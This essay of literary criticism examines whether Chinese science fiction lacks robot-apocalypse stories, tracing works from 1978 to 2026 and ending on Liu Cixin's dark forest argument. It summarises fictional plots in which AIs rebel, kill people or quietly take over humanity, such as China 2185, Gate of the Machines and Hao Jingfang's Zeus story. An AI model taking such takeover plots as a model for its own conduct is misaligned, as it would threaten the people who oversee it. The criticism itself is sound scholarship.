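Science fiction revived after Mao's death in 1976 and boomed from 1978, when the government made its central task the Four Modernisations, a plan to modernise agriculture, industry, defence, and science and technology by the end of the century. The most popular book of the boom, Ye Yonglie's *Little Smarty Travels to the Future* (1978), sold more than 1.5 million copies. In it, a child reporter gets lost and arrives in a city of videophones and plastic houses, where a robot named Iron Egg does the housework. Virginia Conn, a specialist in Chinese science fiction, told the online magazine Domino Theory that Iron Egg's labour frees the mother of the family to be a scholar. A summary translated in *Little Smarty Visits the Future* praises the book's "positive educational value", but one critic in 1980 found Iron Egg disappointing because it was only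 a servant and did no scientific exploration.

Wu Yan sees the years from 1978 to 1983 as a turning point. According to the Berggruen Institute's *AI Narratives in Contemporary Chinese Science Fictions*, the record of a 2020 seminar, he said that earlier stories hardly distinguished between computers, robots and artificial intelligence and portrayed them all as educational, obedient servants. During those years, in his account, writers became interested first in how machines learn and respond to their surroundings, and then in the moral codes that should govern them. Worries about AI that hides its intentions or rebels came later.

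The sequence is a little too neat. Kaman was already learning from experience in 1963, and readers of "Siema" met a rebellious machine that same year. Wu also describes a change in public worries, but the seminar record cites stories as evidence for this, not surveys or letters from readers. His account works better as a description of what interested Chinese authors, which Xiao's own career supports.

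Xiao's "Professor Shalom's Mistake" appeared in December 1980 in *People's Literature*, the country's leading literary magazine. In the story, a professor tries to reform homeless children with the help of robots and fails. The lesson is that a machine can never reproduce a person's distinctive temperament and complicated psychology. Xiao Fan's uncle had made a similar point in 1963, but that story reassured children that people were superior, while this one warned adults against handing certain kinds of work to machines. Zhan Ling links the change to the humanism that spread through Chinese literature after the Cultural Revolution.

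Tong Enzheng's "The Death of the World's First Robot" (1983) adapts the ancient *Liezi* tale of Yan Shi and his winking automaton. Zhan Ling treats the story as a response to calls that year for socialist literature with a Chinese character. The tale thus reached modern science fiction partly through a deliberate search for national material. The death in Tong's title departs from the original, in which the automaton survives.

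### Wei Yahua's robot wife

Wei Yahua, a journalist from Xi'an, wrote the most probing Chinese robot stories of these years. In the first, which appeared in *Beijing Literature* in January 1981, most men have to marry robots because there are too few women. SF Encyclopedia's *Wei Yahua* attributes this to overpopulation, while the scholar Hua Li, interviewed by Domino Theory, attributes it to a preference for sons. The narrator, a scientist, chooses a submissive "traditional Chinese model" named Lili. She follows his orders so literally that she unintentionally destroys his priceless research papers.

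Wei presented the story as demonstrating flaws in Asimov's laws of robotics, which also require robots to obey people. Lili does damage by always obeying, so the first story is not about a machine revolt. It still contains a clear fear of machines, and making Lili more obedient would only make the problem worse.

In the sequel, published in 1982, the husband orders Lili to educate herself. She reads the history of feminism, concludes that he is a chauvinist boor and demands a divorce. Most of the story takes place in court, where the couple argue over her programming, which owes a great deal to China's newly revised marriage law. (Sources disagree about which of the two stories has the title "I Decide to Divorce My Robot Wife".)

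The sequel can reasonably be called a machine-revolt story by a Chinese author, since Lili forms a purpose her owner never intended and acts on it against him. But she does so through a lawsuit, she is probably in the right, and humanity is in no danger. Readers thought the story's target was Chinese society, and marriage in particular. It can be used to refute the existence claim, but only as an example of a mild rebellion.

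The first story won a prize from *Beijing Literature*, and the American magazine *Amazing* printed a combined translation of the two in September 1984. By then critics in China had attacked both, and Wei had moved to realist fiction.

### The campaign against spiritual pollution

In 1979, a debate began in newspapers over whether science fiction belonged to science or to literature. Tong Enzheng wanted it to convey a scientific view of life without having to teach particular facts. The critic Lu Bing replied that science fiction without scientific content was a body whose soul had left it. The debate at first went in the writers' favor, but it then shifted from facts to politics.

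The clearest case is Ye Yonglie's "Reaping What You Sow" (1981). A ruthless egoist has himself cloned, and the equally selfish clone murders him for money. The story is about as close to *Frankenstein* as Chinese fiction of the period came, although the creature is a human being and the motive is greed. Ye said he was depicting selfishness under capitalism. In 1982 a critic in *China Youth Daily* asked where humanity's bright future would be if science developed this horribly. Others accused Ye of polluting both science and literature and of abandoning Marxism. Tong and eleven other authors published a joint letter defending him.

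In October 1983 conservatives in the Communist Party launched the campaign against spiritual pollution, which opposed humanist ideas and Western influences. Within weeks it was also targeting science fiction. *Guangming Daily* reported on 1 November that popular-science officials had found stories spreading pseudo-science, superstition, religious belief, eroticism and discontent with socialism. Four days later *People's Daily* objected to stories about social and political problems, and to those in which criminals and unscrupulous scientists misuse technology. *Wenhui Daily* added escapism and greed for profit. None of these lists includes rebellious robots, although the objection to the misuse of technology would have covered many stories like Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein*.

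The campaign was over by January 1984, but the damage lasted much longer. Ye turned to biography, and Tong looked for other outlets for his imagination. Wang Jinhai, who wrote thrillers, gave up science fiction. Magazines such as *Science Fiction Ocean* closed, and from 1986 only one science fiction magazine remained in China. In *AI in China*, Cao, Zhao and colleagues date the recovery to the late 1980s, but Huang (2021), reviewing Hua Li's *Chinese Science Fiction during the Post-Mao Cultural Thaw*, finds no robust revival before the 1990s.

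Illness and funding cuts contributed to the collapse alongside politics. A stroke had ended Zheng Wenguang's science fiction writing in April 1983, six months before the campaign began. In December 1984 the government withdrew subsidies from many local literary magazines and told others to work towards supporting themselves. Zhan Ling attributes the closures to both political and financial causes.

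Scientists fared better because, as Cao and colleagues note, special policy limits shielded them from the campaign. Officials were thus protecting research while they punished fiction about it. According to Noema, the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence had already begun in 1981, partly as an effort to separate the field from pseudoscience and science fiction. The novels of these years are therefore a risky basis for inferring what Chinese AI scientists thought about machines.

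### Culture or institutions?

If editors and officials kept dark machine stories out of print, the shortage of such stories is weak evidence of what Chinese people feared or wanted to read. Critics attacked both "Siema" and Ye's clone for their frightening picture of what science might create, which is direct evidence for this institutional explanation. Access to foreign books was also limited. Kunze, drawing on the sinologist Rudolf Wagner, notes that the dystopian Soviet fiction of the 1920s did not reach China, and that the Sino-Soviet split later kept out the Soviet authors who revived its critical spirit.

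Kunze also shows that authors who wanted to write about the misuse of science tended to set their stories abroad. In "The Patent of Sassoon" (1980), a professor in "a certain developed country" builds a mind-reading computer after his daughter's suicide, and it reveals a world full of lies. In Chinese settings, similar machines help the police catch spies and let separated lovers share their thoughts, and nobody worries about privacy. Authors could evidently imagine the dangers of such a machine, but they found it easier to depict them in a foreign country.

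Soviet publishers also answered to a Communist party and treated science fiction as a way to spread knowledge, yet Dneprov wrote "Siema" in the Soviet Union in 1958. Soviet philosophers were still debating whether machines could think, while Mao had settled the question in China. One story cannot prove much, but it suggests that what the party said about thinking machines mattered more than party control itself.

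The institutional explanation accounts less well for what authors wrote when they had more freedom. Around 1980, little-known writers filled regional magazines with stories that broke many of the old rules. One hostile critic listed titles full of ghosts, corpses and monsters. People willing to publish those could presumably have written about a murderous robot, but none of the Chinese robots that Kunze, Zhan Ling and Zhang describe kills anyone. When Chinese astronauts visit advanced planets in these magazines' stories, robots run the farms and factories or do the chores, and the aliens are always friendly.

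Kunze argues that the authors had absorbed the optimism and social control of the Mao years so thoroughly that they reproduced them unprompted. This is plausible but hard to test, because almost any story would fit if dark stories set abroad count as evidence of control and cheerful stories count as evidence of internalised control.

Some authors probably just believed in the future they described. Wagner read this fiction as "lobby literature", in which scientists showed officials what they could achieve if given what they wanted. Hua Li instead calls the authors "in-house advocates" of the government's own programme. Huang objects that this view makes it hard to understand why the authorities turned on them so fiercely. But even without censorship, neither a lobbyist for science nor an advocate of modernisation would have much use for a robot apocalypse. Hua Li also finds that many of the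 stories about new technology ignored ethics entirely. Suoranta, however, reports in another review of *Chinese Science Fiction during the Post-Mao Cultural Thaw* that cautionary notes became more common as the period went on, as one would expect if looser control let more doubt into print.

Pressure on writers and their own convictions probably worked together to keep killer robots out of fiction, and both belonged to a particular political period. These decades therefore offer little support for commentators who attribute the absence to an age-old Chinese ease with technology, or for critics who assume that writers would have produced many robot-apocalypse stories if they had been allowed to.

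The state now encourages science fiction, which can also influence what authors write. Hua Li told Domino Theory that government support had helped make the genre popular. She thinks showcases such as the dancing robots on state television's 2025 Spring Festival Gala push writers towards positive robot stories. Conn points out that literature still needs official approval, and that technology companies working with the government often back science fiction. Her example is *AI 2041*, by the novelist Chen Qiufan and the technologist Kai-Fu Lee, who has large financial stakes in technologies the book describes. She adds that Chinese authors often criticize new technology, but thinks even their critical stories make it seem inevitable.

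Conn also believes that robot uprisings are much rarer in Chinese science fiction than in American. This supports the rarity claim, although it is a specialist's impression rather than a count. She and Nathaniel Isaacson suggest that part of the explanation lies in the United States, where the history of slavery makes people nervous about handing housework even to a machine. If they are right, the abundance of robot uprisings in American fiction may need explaining more than their scarcity in China. Official encouragement could still contribute, but its effect would be much harder to detect than that of the attacks of 1983, because an author who never starts a story about a murderous robot leaves no banned manuscript as evidence.

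## Machine revolt in Chinese fiction since 1989

In 1989 Liu Cixin, who later became famous for the Three-Body trilogy, was a computer engineer at a power plant in Shanxi. That year he finished *China 2185*, a novel in which software seizes control of China. It circulated online and gave him a reputation as China's first cyberpunk author, but as of 2026 no publisher had formally printed it. It is one of several works since 1989 that critics can cite against the claim that China has no robot-apocalypse stories. These works vary widely in how well they fit the definition of a machine-revolt story and in how many people are likely to have read them.

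### An uprising of digital minds

At the start of *China 2185*, an engineer slips into Mao Zedong's mausoleum and scans Mao's brain. He also scans the brains of five other dead men and recreates all six as computer programs. China's citizens vote in a vast online assembly to let the programs onto the national network. One program is a copy of a very old man who killed himself because he hated how progressive the country had become. It clones itself, and the clones found a state called the Republic of Huaxia. They take over the country's security systems, destroy neon lights and shut nightclubs. When China's leader tries to stop them, they send unmanned combat vehicles to kill her. Foreign powers prepare to attack China with nuclear weapons to eradicate the clones, and she saves the country only by cutting off the power everywhere. This wipes out the clones but also kills many people.

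*China 2185* counts as a machine-revolt story because the clones decide for themselves to attack. It comes close to a robot apocalypse, although only one country is at risk. But the rebel is a copy of a person, and he wants what he wanted when he was alive. He objects to bikini advertisements and modern manners, not to humanity as such. The digital Mao takes no part in the uprising and finds it rather amusing. Hua Li reads the rebel's republic as a caricature of the 1983 campaign against spiritual pollution. On that reading, the villains stand for the people who had nearly ended Chinese science fiction six years before the novel.

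A defender of the absence claim could therefore fairly describe much of this novel as being about the old tyrannising the young, but it also expresses a fear of technology. The clones are dangerous because they can copy themselves without limit and get past any defence, and afterwards the leader decides that the next network should not be open to everyone. The lack of a printed edition is a bigger obstacle to using the novel as evidence against the familiarity version of the claim.

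### Wang Jinkang's heirs to humanity

Far more people read Wang Jinkang, an engineer at an oil-machinery company who began writing after telling stories to his ten-year-old son. In 1993 he sent one of them to *Science Fiction World*, then the only science fiction magazine in China. Zhao Haihong notes in *Wang Jinkang* (2013) that the magazine's chief editor has called the 1990s "the Wang Jinkang era". Zhao, who also writes science fiction, estimates that Wang accounted for half of the field in those years, though this is presumably meant as praise and not as a measured figure.

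His most admired story of the decade, "The Song of Life", won the top Galaxy Award, the magazine's annual prize, in 1995. A small robot named Yuanyuan has acquired the will to survive, which in the story has a physical basis that scientists can find and reproduce. The heroine, Kong Zheyun, loves him as a little brother, but he is also the ancestor of a new kind of being that will displace humanity. In anguish, she picks up a gun that her father has dropped and prepares to kill Yuanyuan. She expects this only to delay humanity's inevitable defeat a little.

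Like Samuel Butler's essay on machines as humanity's successors, the story is about machines replacing humans rather than revolting against them. In Zhao's account, Yuanyuan attacks nobody, and the only character about to commit violence is human. Kong is ready to shoot someone she loves over what his descendants will do, which gives the story more dread than many stories about rebellion, but a count limited to rebellions would leave it out.

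Wang's first published story, "The Return of Adam" (1993), takes the opposite attitude to the same prospect. An astronaut comes home to find that people with computer chips in their brains have taken over the earth. He accepts a chip, hoping to become clever enough to overthrow them, but once he has it he sees that he and his fellow conspirator have been like the last two old monkeys who refuse to use fire. Zhao praises Wang for avoiding the cliché in which humans always win, which suggests she thought readers already knew plenty of stories about such contests.

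CUHK's *Wang Jinkang 王晉康 1948-*, a profile from the Chinese University of Hong Kong, describes the replacement of humans by more advanced life forms as a frequent subject of his. In some of his other works, created beings actually destroy the people or creatures responsible for them:

- In "Seeding Mercury" (2002), humans plant a new form of metal nanomachine life on Mercury, and a disabled billionaire stays behind as its guardian, waking once every ten million years. A billion years later, his worshippers hold a frenzied ceremony to revive him. They expose his body to the sun, which burns it to ash, and then declare him a false god to escape the blame. They kill him through an excess of devotion, so this is a case of harm without rebellion.
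- In the novel *Yu wu tong zai* (2011), benevolent aliens exhaust themselves spreading life to other worlds, and one of the civilisations they planted destroys their own. This is very close to what Asimov meant by the Frankenstein complex, but the destroyers are not machines and humans did not make them.

Wang has clearly thought a great deal about what creators have to fear from their creations. But none of these plots has a human-built machine deciding to attack humans, so his work is weaker evidence against the claim that China has no robot-apocalypse stories than his titles suggest.

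### A war of extermination that won two prizes

Unlike Wang's stories, Jiang Bo's novel *Gate of the Machines* depicts AI turning against humanity and starting a world war to destroy it, according to Liu Cixin's 2018 review in Wenhui Daily. The humans are divided between people who have rebuilt their bodies with machinery and "original" people who have not. These two groups and the super-AI fight one another and sometimes form unstable alliances. Liu compares the original humans to a tuft of grass in front of a bulldozer. To survive, they have to merge with machines too.

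Jiang's novel is a robot apocalypse by a Chinese author for Chinese readers, so it refutes the literal claim that China has no such stories. The book is not obscure, either. China Daily's *Gate of Memories wins Chinese sci-fi award* (2018), which seems to have mistranslated the title, reports that Jiang won the prize for best saga novel at the Xingyun Awards for science fiction in Chinese. Wu (2019), in *'Gate of the Machines' wins China's highest sci-fi award*, reports for the state broadcaster CGTN that the book also won the Galaxy Award for best novel, worth 100,000 yuan.

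In 2018 *Wenhui Daily*, which had joined the attacks on science fiction in 1983, published Liu's praise of a novel for facing the darkest possibilities of the future. State media announced both of the book's prizes. If Chinese authors still write few stories about robot apocalypses, a ban on the subject cannot be the whole reason.

Liu devotes more of his review to the merging of people and machines than to the war. He describes several pressures that could force everyone to accept merging, such as competition from people who already have. His example is the South African runner Oscar Pistorius, whose carbon-fibre legs drew objections that they gave him an unfair advantage over able-bodied athletes. Liu writes that readers will pray for Jiang's future not to come true, but he also thinks the survivors might build a more brilliant civilisation than the old one.

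The heroes of *The Terminator* fight to remain as they are, whereas Jiang's and Wang's characters survive by becoming partly machine. Two Chinese authors and one film are not enough to show that this is a national difference. The British author Arthur C. Clarke, whom Liu admires, also had humans turn into something beyond human, as Xiuqi Huang points out in *Nonhuman Sentience and the SF Other* (2024), a thesis comparing Chinese and English-language science fiction.

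Liu ends by quoting a robot from the American television series *Westworld*, who tells humans that time will turn them to ash while a new god walks the earth. He evidently expected readers of a Shanghai newspaper to understand the quotation. This is a small piece of evidence against the claim that Chinese readers are unfamiliar with robot-apocalypse stories, though the story he quotes is imported.

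### Other artificial gods

Jiang's "Gate of the Machines" also appears in *Artificial Gods*, an anthology of 14 stories by 12 Chinese authors. Shine's *Science fiction writers imagine an AI future* reports that all the stories concern relations between humans and AI and worries about the future. Some of the AIs are powerful destroyers and others are innocent creatures. The article does not say how many are of each kind, so the anthology is further evidence that dark AI stories exist in China, but it does not show how common they are.

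The anthology's editor, Liu Weijia, told Shine that many people considered it groundless to worry about AI until 2016, when AlphaGo, a program built by Google DeepMind, defeated leading players of the board game Go. Though he edits science fiction, Liu credits the match rather than stories with changing people's minds. Wang had introduced readers to Yuanyuan two decades earlier. *Sociotechnical Imaginaries in Contemporary Chinese Science Fiction* (Nummi 2022) reports that two people inside the Chinese government called the match a "Sputnik moment", meaning a spur to catch up. The match apparently made some people more worried about AI and others more eager to build it.

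Yan Xi's novel *The Age of God-Making* (2023) is about how a machine might develop purposes of its own. Peng (2024), in *2023 年度中文长篇科幻小说创作综述* ("A Comprehensive Overview of Chinese Long-form Science Fiction Novels, 2023"), calls it one of the year's two essential books. In the novel, an online shopping company builds translation software called Wanguobao as a Chinese alternative to an American rival, Guge. Both become conscious and compete with each other. Yan devotes two chapters to a lecture in which the designer explains how he did it. Wanguobao learns to think from the human languages it translates, and its awakening depends on the questions of who it is, what it wants, and why.

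Peng writes that Wanguobao eventually acts of its own free will, even when this may endanger humanity. That meets most of the definition of a revolt, though Peng does not describe Wanguobao attacking anyone. He links the new interest in AI novels to the release of ChatGPT at the end of 2022, and says that major Chinese novels about AI had been rare in recent years. He also praises two of the year's other leading novels, both about Chinese space solar power stations, for their cultural confidence. Those two fit Selina Xu's account of Chinese science fiction as a literature of national strength and vast engineering much better than Yan's novel does.

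### Machines that rule without a revolt

Some Chinese stories show AI ruling humanity but don't describe an uprising. Han Song's *Red Star Over America* (2000) is set in 2066, when the United States is fighting its second civil war and China has become a superpower. According to Nummi, China achieved this by submitting to Amando, an AI that determines the course of everyone's life in advance and makes people as happy as it can. Amando proves useless when aliens arrive.

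Hao Jingfang, who won a Hugo Award for *Folding Beijing*, imagines something similar in "Humanity's Island", from her 2017 collection *Humanity's Other Shore*. In Xiuqi Huang's summary, a spaceship captain returns to Earth after more than a century in frozen sleep and finds a global network called Zeus in charge. People have brain chips that make them cleverer and suppress their emotions, and they do whatever Zeus instructs. When the captain objects that they have lost their free will, Zeus replies that they never had any. He takes some of them to an island that Zeus cannot reach.

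In *Zhurong on Mars*, a story in Urbanomic's *Machine Decision Is Not Final*, the title character gains power by being good at its job. It always meets its quotas early, so people put it in charge of the city's traffic, then the climate, and eventually the music in public places and the watering of the gardens.

These stories do not fit well into the categories of rebellion, harmful obedience, replacement and weapons. Zeus has subjugated humanity, which is one of the two possible stakes of a robot apocalypse, but Huang's summary mentions no war or moment when Zeus turned on its makers. The captain discovers that humans have lost control and that most people no longer wish to regain it. Anyone who searches Chinese fiction for killer robots will miss such stories, although Hao at least wrote hers out of real concern. She has worked on a research project about AI and employment, and in an essay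 in the same collection she worries that humans will come to resemble AI.

### Robots with other troubles

Fei Dao's robots seem very different from machines that revolt. *The Storytelling Robot* (Fei Dao and Ash, 2025) is an English version of a tale Fei Dao published in 2013. A king who loves only stories has his scientists build a robot to tell them, and orders it to tell him only the most marvellous ones. One night it stops in the middle of a tale, as an invincible army charges an unbreakable wall. It has calculated two endings and finds them equally good. The king orders it to continue with either one. The robot cannot obey both commands, so it shuts down.

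The scientists repair the robot, but they warn that it has developed something like a principle and now far exceeds their understanding. Fei Dao does not turn this into a horror story. The king calls the scientists useless idiots, grows old, and becomes vaguely fond of the robot, which tells him that it too can suffer. After he dies, the scientists wipe the robot's memory and put the machine in a museum. The robot's one act of disobedience harms nobody, and people cause the only serious injury in the story.

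Nummi's thesis treats another Fei Dao story, "The Robot Who Liked to Tell Tall Tales", as a picture of AI that nobody can explain, and Xia Jia's "Goodnight, Melancholy" as a picture of emotionally intelligent AI. Xia Jia also wrote "Night Journey of the Dragon-Horse", in which, according to the Publishers Weekly review of *Invisible Planets*, machines have outlived the humans who engineered them. The review does not suggest that the machines caused the humans' disappearance, though a revolt could have the same aftermath.

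These stories do not show that their writers find AI reassuring. At the Berggruen seminar in 2020, Fei Dao said that humans and AI might come to have such different values that coexistence and trust would be extremely difficult. The novelist Baoshu said in the same discussion that strong AI, meaning AI with a mind at least equal to a human's, can feel dreadful to imagine. Xia Jia's *The AI Story Is Not Done* lists roles that an author can give an AI, including slave, lover, devil, god and Leviathan, so she is familiar with the frightening versions. A handful of plots is therefore a poor guide to what the writers fear, and an even poorer guide to what a country fears.

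Chen Qiufan writes mainly about what AI does to people's lives. Zhao Yao argues in *Scientific Reflection and Soul Saving in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that Chen's collection *Algorithms for Life* is less about AI as a threat than about where people under its influence should go. *AI 2041*, which Chen wrote with Kai-Fu Lee, includes "The Job Savior", a story about automation and jobs. Blood Knife's unsympathetic review, *The Digital Age of Enlightenment*, complains that the book presents universal basic income as inevitable and dismisses a future of rigid castes as merely a worst case. In the book, AI becomes a weapon of the powerful only if nobody keeps it in check. The dangers it describes are therefore replacement by AI and the misuse of AI by other people.

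Some authors now face the prospect of replacement in their own work. In October 2025 China Daily interviewed a writer named Wang, who had once joked that future authors would be performers in a heritage museum. He said few people understood the idea ten years earlier, but it now seemed possible. Li (2026), in *Interview with Chinese sci-fi writer*, reports that the rules for the 2026 Galaxy Awards provided for scrutiny of AI-generated entries that weren't properly labelled. Chen won the award for best original book that September with *Ocean Break*, and the judges left the prize for best long novel vacant. Chen has experimented with AI in his writing since 2017 and treats it as a partner, though he finds its prose "too smooth, like glass that leaves no fingerprints".

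Feng (2026), in *Beyond poetic nostalgia*, offers a general description that suits Chen well. According to Feng, nearly all contemporary Chinese science fiction authors, including the pessimists, accept that technology transforms society, and they direct their doubts mostly at human nature and institutions. This is a more precise version of the difference in emphasis that Xu describes, and it allows for plenty of gloom. Feng gives no figures for "nearly all", however, and *Gate of the Machines* would be an exception at least in part. Many Western authors also blame people rather than machines, as Čapek partly did in *R.U.R.*

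### How scholars sort the stories

At the Berggruen seminar, Wu Yan said that Chinese stories about AI had grown in number and variety since 1984, and that many recent ones concern competition and conflict between humans and the species that come after them. That description fits the work of Wang Jinkang and Jiang Bo, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that Chinese authors see AI only as a helpful tool. Wu also said that stories from 1984 to 2000 need more study. *China 2185* and "The Song of Life" both date from those years, so the period may contain other examples that scholars have not yet discussed.

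Sanfeng, a researcher at the same university as Wu, sorts stories by whether they are set in the near, middle or far future. He finds that recent authors have moved from robots that follow built-in rules to AIs that learn through neural networks, as the technology has. He also says that *Black Mirror*, the British television series about technology going wrong, has enormously influenced near-future stories by Xia Jia, Baoshu, Chen and Hao. These authors evidently know recent Western stories of this kind and have adapted them. Sanfeng wants fiction to soothe "a fearful public", so he assumes that the public is afraid, while other commentators are trying to explain why it isn't.

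Neither man sorts stories by whether the machine rebels. Sanfeng's categories also mix description with advice, since he thinks authors should focus on the emotional and ethical conflicts that AI is already causing. If young authors agree with him, they will write fewer robot apocalypses because current problems interest them more, whether or not they think an apocalypse is likely.

Xiuqi Huang makes the most detailed comparison of the two traditions in her chapter on AI, which covers the six stories in Hao Jingfang's *Humanity's Other Shore* and the 31 in Asimov's *The Complete Robot*. Asimov's robots grow more human as they advance, and one has surgery to make his body biologically human. Hao's AIs become less human, treating emotions as a defect and people as data. Huang connects Asimov's approach to his dislike of the Frankenstein complex, and Hao's to her fear that people will surrender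 their independence to digital systems.

This comparison depends on the choice of authors, since Asimov was an exception among his colleagues. It makes American writers seem at ease with robots and Chinese writers uneasy, the reverse of the usual contrast. Even Asimov's stories are not wholly reassuring, and in "…That Thou Art Mindful of Him" two robots reason that they are better human beings than biological humans and ought to be in charge.

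Huang offers a close reading of Hao and does not claim that Hao represents China. In a later chapter she criticises the idea of "Chinese-style" science fiction, because people who define it by its difference from Western work reduce a varied literature to a few exotic traits. Xia Jia likewise told the seminar that there is no essential "Chineseness", and that the differences come from China's particular experience of modernisation. Both objections apply to the claim that Chinese robots are gentle by nature.

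### How famous titles mislead

None of these scholars counts Chinese and Western stories by plot. Peng comes closest, using a database that lists more than 100 Chinese science fiction novels for 2023, but he discusses only a selection and groups them by subject rather than by what the machines do. *From Computable Society to Predictive Mutual Alienation*, an essay on a personal website, says that Chinese fiction about societies run by information systems was less anxious than its Western equivalent. Its evidence is mainly the work of two authors, Ye Yonglie and Zheng Wenguang.

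Such selections can mislead badly. Suppose authors in Northland and Southland publish equal numbers of AI stories, with the same share of machine revolts. Northland's film studios prefer action and make its revolt stories famous, while Southland's translators and teachers prefer quiet stories.

| | Northland | Southland |
|---|---|---|
| AI stories published | 200 | 200 |
| Machine revolts among them | 20 (10%) | 20 (10%) |
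| Famous AI stories | 5 | 5 |
| Machine revolts among the famous ones | 4 (80%) | 0 (0%) |

Writers in the two countries are equally fond of the machine-revolt plot, but a commentator who compares only the famous titles will conclude that Southland has no tradition of it. To prove the commentator wrong, a critic can search Southland's old magazines and publish a list of all 20 revolts. The facts in both accounts are true, but readers who see the list without the other 180 stories may decide that Southland is obsessed with murderous machines.

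Ken Liu translated both of the stories in Nummi's thesis into English and selected the 13 stories in *Invisible Planets*, so his taste strongly influences what foreigners think Chinese authors write about. This could make machine revolts seem rarer in Chinese fiction than they are. The list of counterexamples from *China 2185* to *Gate of the Machines* has the opposite bias, because people compile such lists by looking for revolts.

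If the claim is about which stories people in China know, however, the famous titles are the right ones to examine. The Chinese novels may matter less to this question than their prizes suggest. Fei Dao said in 2013 that most Chinese readers gave up science fiction when they left university and started work, although he hoped the success of the Three-Body trilogy would change this. A Galaxy Award shows what enthusiasts admire, and many people in China may never have heard of *Gate of the Machines*.

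To test the rarity version of the claim, a count could begin with the database that Peng used and a similar list of Western novels from the same year. Deciding which stories to include would be the hard part. If 5 of Southland's 20 revolts were borderline cases like *China 2185* or "Humanity's Island", a strict reader would put the share at 7.5 per cent and a generous one at 10. A difference between China and the West would have to exceed that 2.5-point gap before anyone could confidently attribute it to the stories rather than to how they were classified.

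## Liu Cixin's Three-Body trilogy and the dark forest argument

Liu Cixin's Three-Body trilogy is the most famous work of Chinese science fiction, and near its end an unknown enemy destroys the solar system. The three novels are *The Three-Body Problem*, which began appearing in *Science Fiction World* in 2006, *The Dark Forest* (2008) and *Death's End* (2010). Many people who have never heard of *Gate of the Machines* know this story, so it is important for judging which disasters are familiar to Chinese readers. The enemies are aliens rather than machines, but the reasoning that makes them dangerous, which Liu calls the dark forest, has a lot in common with the reasoning behind some fears of AI.

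### Earth and Trisolaris

Ye Wenjie, a Chinese astrophysicist at a radio observatory, receives a message from Trisolaris, a planet with three suns and a disastrously unstable climate. The sender is a pacifist who warns her that a reply will bring an attack on Earth. She replies anyway. The Trisolarans launch an invasion fleet that needs about four centuries to arrive, and meanwhile sabotage human physics so that Earth cannot overtake them.

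In the second novel, as Chenchen Zhang recounts in *The ‘Three-Body Problem’, the Imperative of Survival* (2024), the "cosmic sociologist" Luo Ji works out that someone will destroy any civilisation whose location becomes known. He threatens to broadcast the position of Trisolaris, which would expose Earth as well, and the invasion stops. From then on one person, the Swordholder, must always be ready to send the broadcast. The Trisolarans rate Luo Ji's "degree of deterrence" at about 90 per cent and his successor Cheng Xin's at 10 per cent. They attack as soon as she takes over, and she cannot bring herself to send the broadcast, which would doom both worlds.

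A human crew far out in space sends the broadcast instead, and another civilisation destroys Trisolaris. Later an unseen attacker collapses the solar system into two dimensions. Of the people still living there, only Cheng Xin and a friend escape, in a ship that travels at light speed.

### From two axioms to a dark forest

Luo Ji starts from two axioms that Ye gives him. The first is that survival is a civilisation's primary need. In *Dark Forest Theory*, a blog post that rebuilds the argument with game theory, Ou (2026) takes this to mean that a civilisation prefers any outcome in which it survives to any in which it does not, so no gain from trade or friendship can make up for extinction.

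The second axiom is that civilisations keep expanding while the total matter in the universe stays constant. One civilisation's growth must therefore eventually take matter from the others.

The argument so far makes civilisations rivals, but rivals on Earth often trade or sign treaties. Luo Ji rules that out with the "chain of suspicion". If civilisation A discovers civilisation B, it cannot tell whether B is benevolent, whether B believes A is benevolent, what B thinks A believes about B, and so on without end. Discover's *China's 'Dark Forest' Answer to 'Star Wars' Optimism* attributes the difficulty to the enormous distances between civilisations and to how different their biology and societies are likely to be. A message of peace does not help, because a hostile civilisation would send the same one.

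A might still leave B alone if B were weak. The last premise, the "technological explosion", rules this out because a civilisation can make huge technical advances in less time than a message or a fleet takes to travel between stars. B may have only steam engines when its light sets out towards A, and warships by the time A's answer arrives.

A therefore has every reason to keep quiet. If it detects B and waits, B may grow strong or find A first, while a successful strike ends the danger. B can reason the same way, which gives A another reason to hurry. Liu compares each civilisation to an armed hunter creeping through a dark forest, who shoots at any life he finds, even a baby or an old man. This would also answer the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why a universe with so many planets shows no sign of anyone else, because the others would be hiding or dead.

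The novel contains a small-scale version of the dark forest argument with no aliens. After a single Trisolaran probe wipes out Earth's space fleet, five human ships escape, each with about 2,000 people aboard. Their commanders realise that attacking the other ships would improve their own chances of survival, and that the other commanders must realise it too, so they open fire on one another. The crews speak the same languages and grew up on the same planet, so in Liu's telling the logic depends more on isolation, scarcity and very high stakes than on alien minds.

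Most of these ideas are not especially Chinese. In *The Forge of God* (1987), the American novelist Greg Bear compared humanity to a lost infant whose crying attracts wolves. In *The Dark Forest hypothesis is absurd* (2024), the economics writer Noah Smith mentions the earlier American author David Brin, who, like his contemporaries, imagined civilisations hiding from a few killers. Smith identifies Liu's new idea as the claim that killing is the rational choice for every civilisation.

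### A worked illustration

The numbers below are an illustration and do not come from Liu. Suppose a civilisation has detected another and must choose between striking it and staying silent. Let *p* be the chance that the other becomes a lethal threat, *L* the loss if the worst happens, *c* the cost of a strike, and *r* the chance that striking exposes the attacker to someone who then destroys it. Silence has an expected loss of *p* × *L*. Striking costs *c* and adds an expected loss of *r* × *L*. Striking is therefore better when

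*p* × *L* > *c* + *r* × *L*

Suppose *L* is 1,000, *p* is 0.02 and *c* is 1. The expected loss from silence is then 20. If *r* is 0.005, the expected loss from striking is 1 + 5 = 6, so the civilisation should strike. If *r* is 0.03, the expected loss from striking is 1 + 30 = 31, so it should stay silent. The two losses are equal at *r* = 0.019.

In both cases the neighbour is 98 per cent likely to be harmless. A civilisation that follows the rule when *r* is 0.005 will therefore act rationally each time and still destroy 49 harmless neighbours for every dangerous one.

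A large loss *L* does not necessarily favour striking, because *L* appears on both sides of the comparison. As *L* grows, the resources used in the strike stop mattering, and the rule becomes to strike if the danger from the neighbour, *p*, is larger than the danger from striking, *r*.

The rule also assumes that strikes always work. If only some succeed, the benefit of striking shrinks in proportion. With *r* at 0.005, striking would be worthwhile only if at least 30 per cent of strikes succeeded.

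### Objections to the premises

In Andrews's National Geographic article *What if aliens exist—but they're just hiding from us?*, the astrophysicist Moiya McTier objects to the assumption that every civilisation puts survival first and draws the same fearful conclusion. Cultures on Earth do not all behave alike, she says. Some members of an alien society might be more curious than afraid, and a single group that sent a greeting would reveal the rest. The humans in the trilogy also reject the first axiom for a time. After decades of militarism and poverty, they decide that humane values should come before the survival of civilisation, and both culture and technology flourish until the Trisolaran probe arrives.

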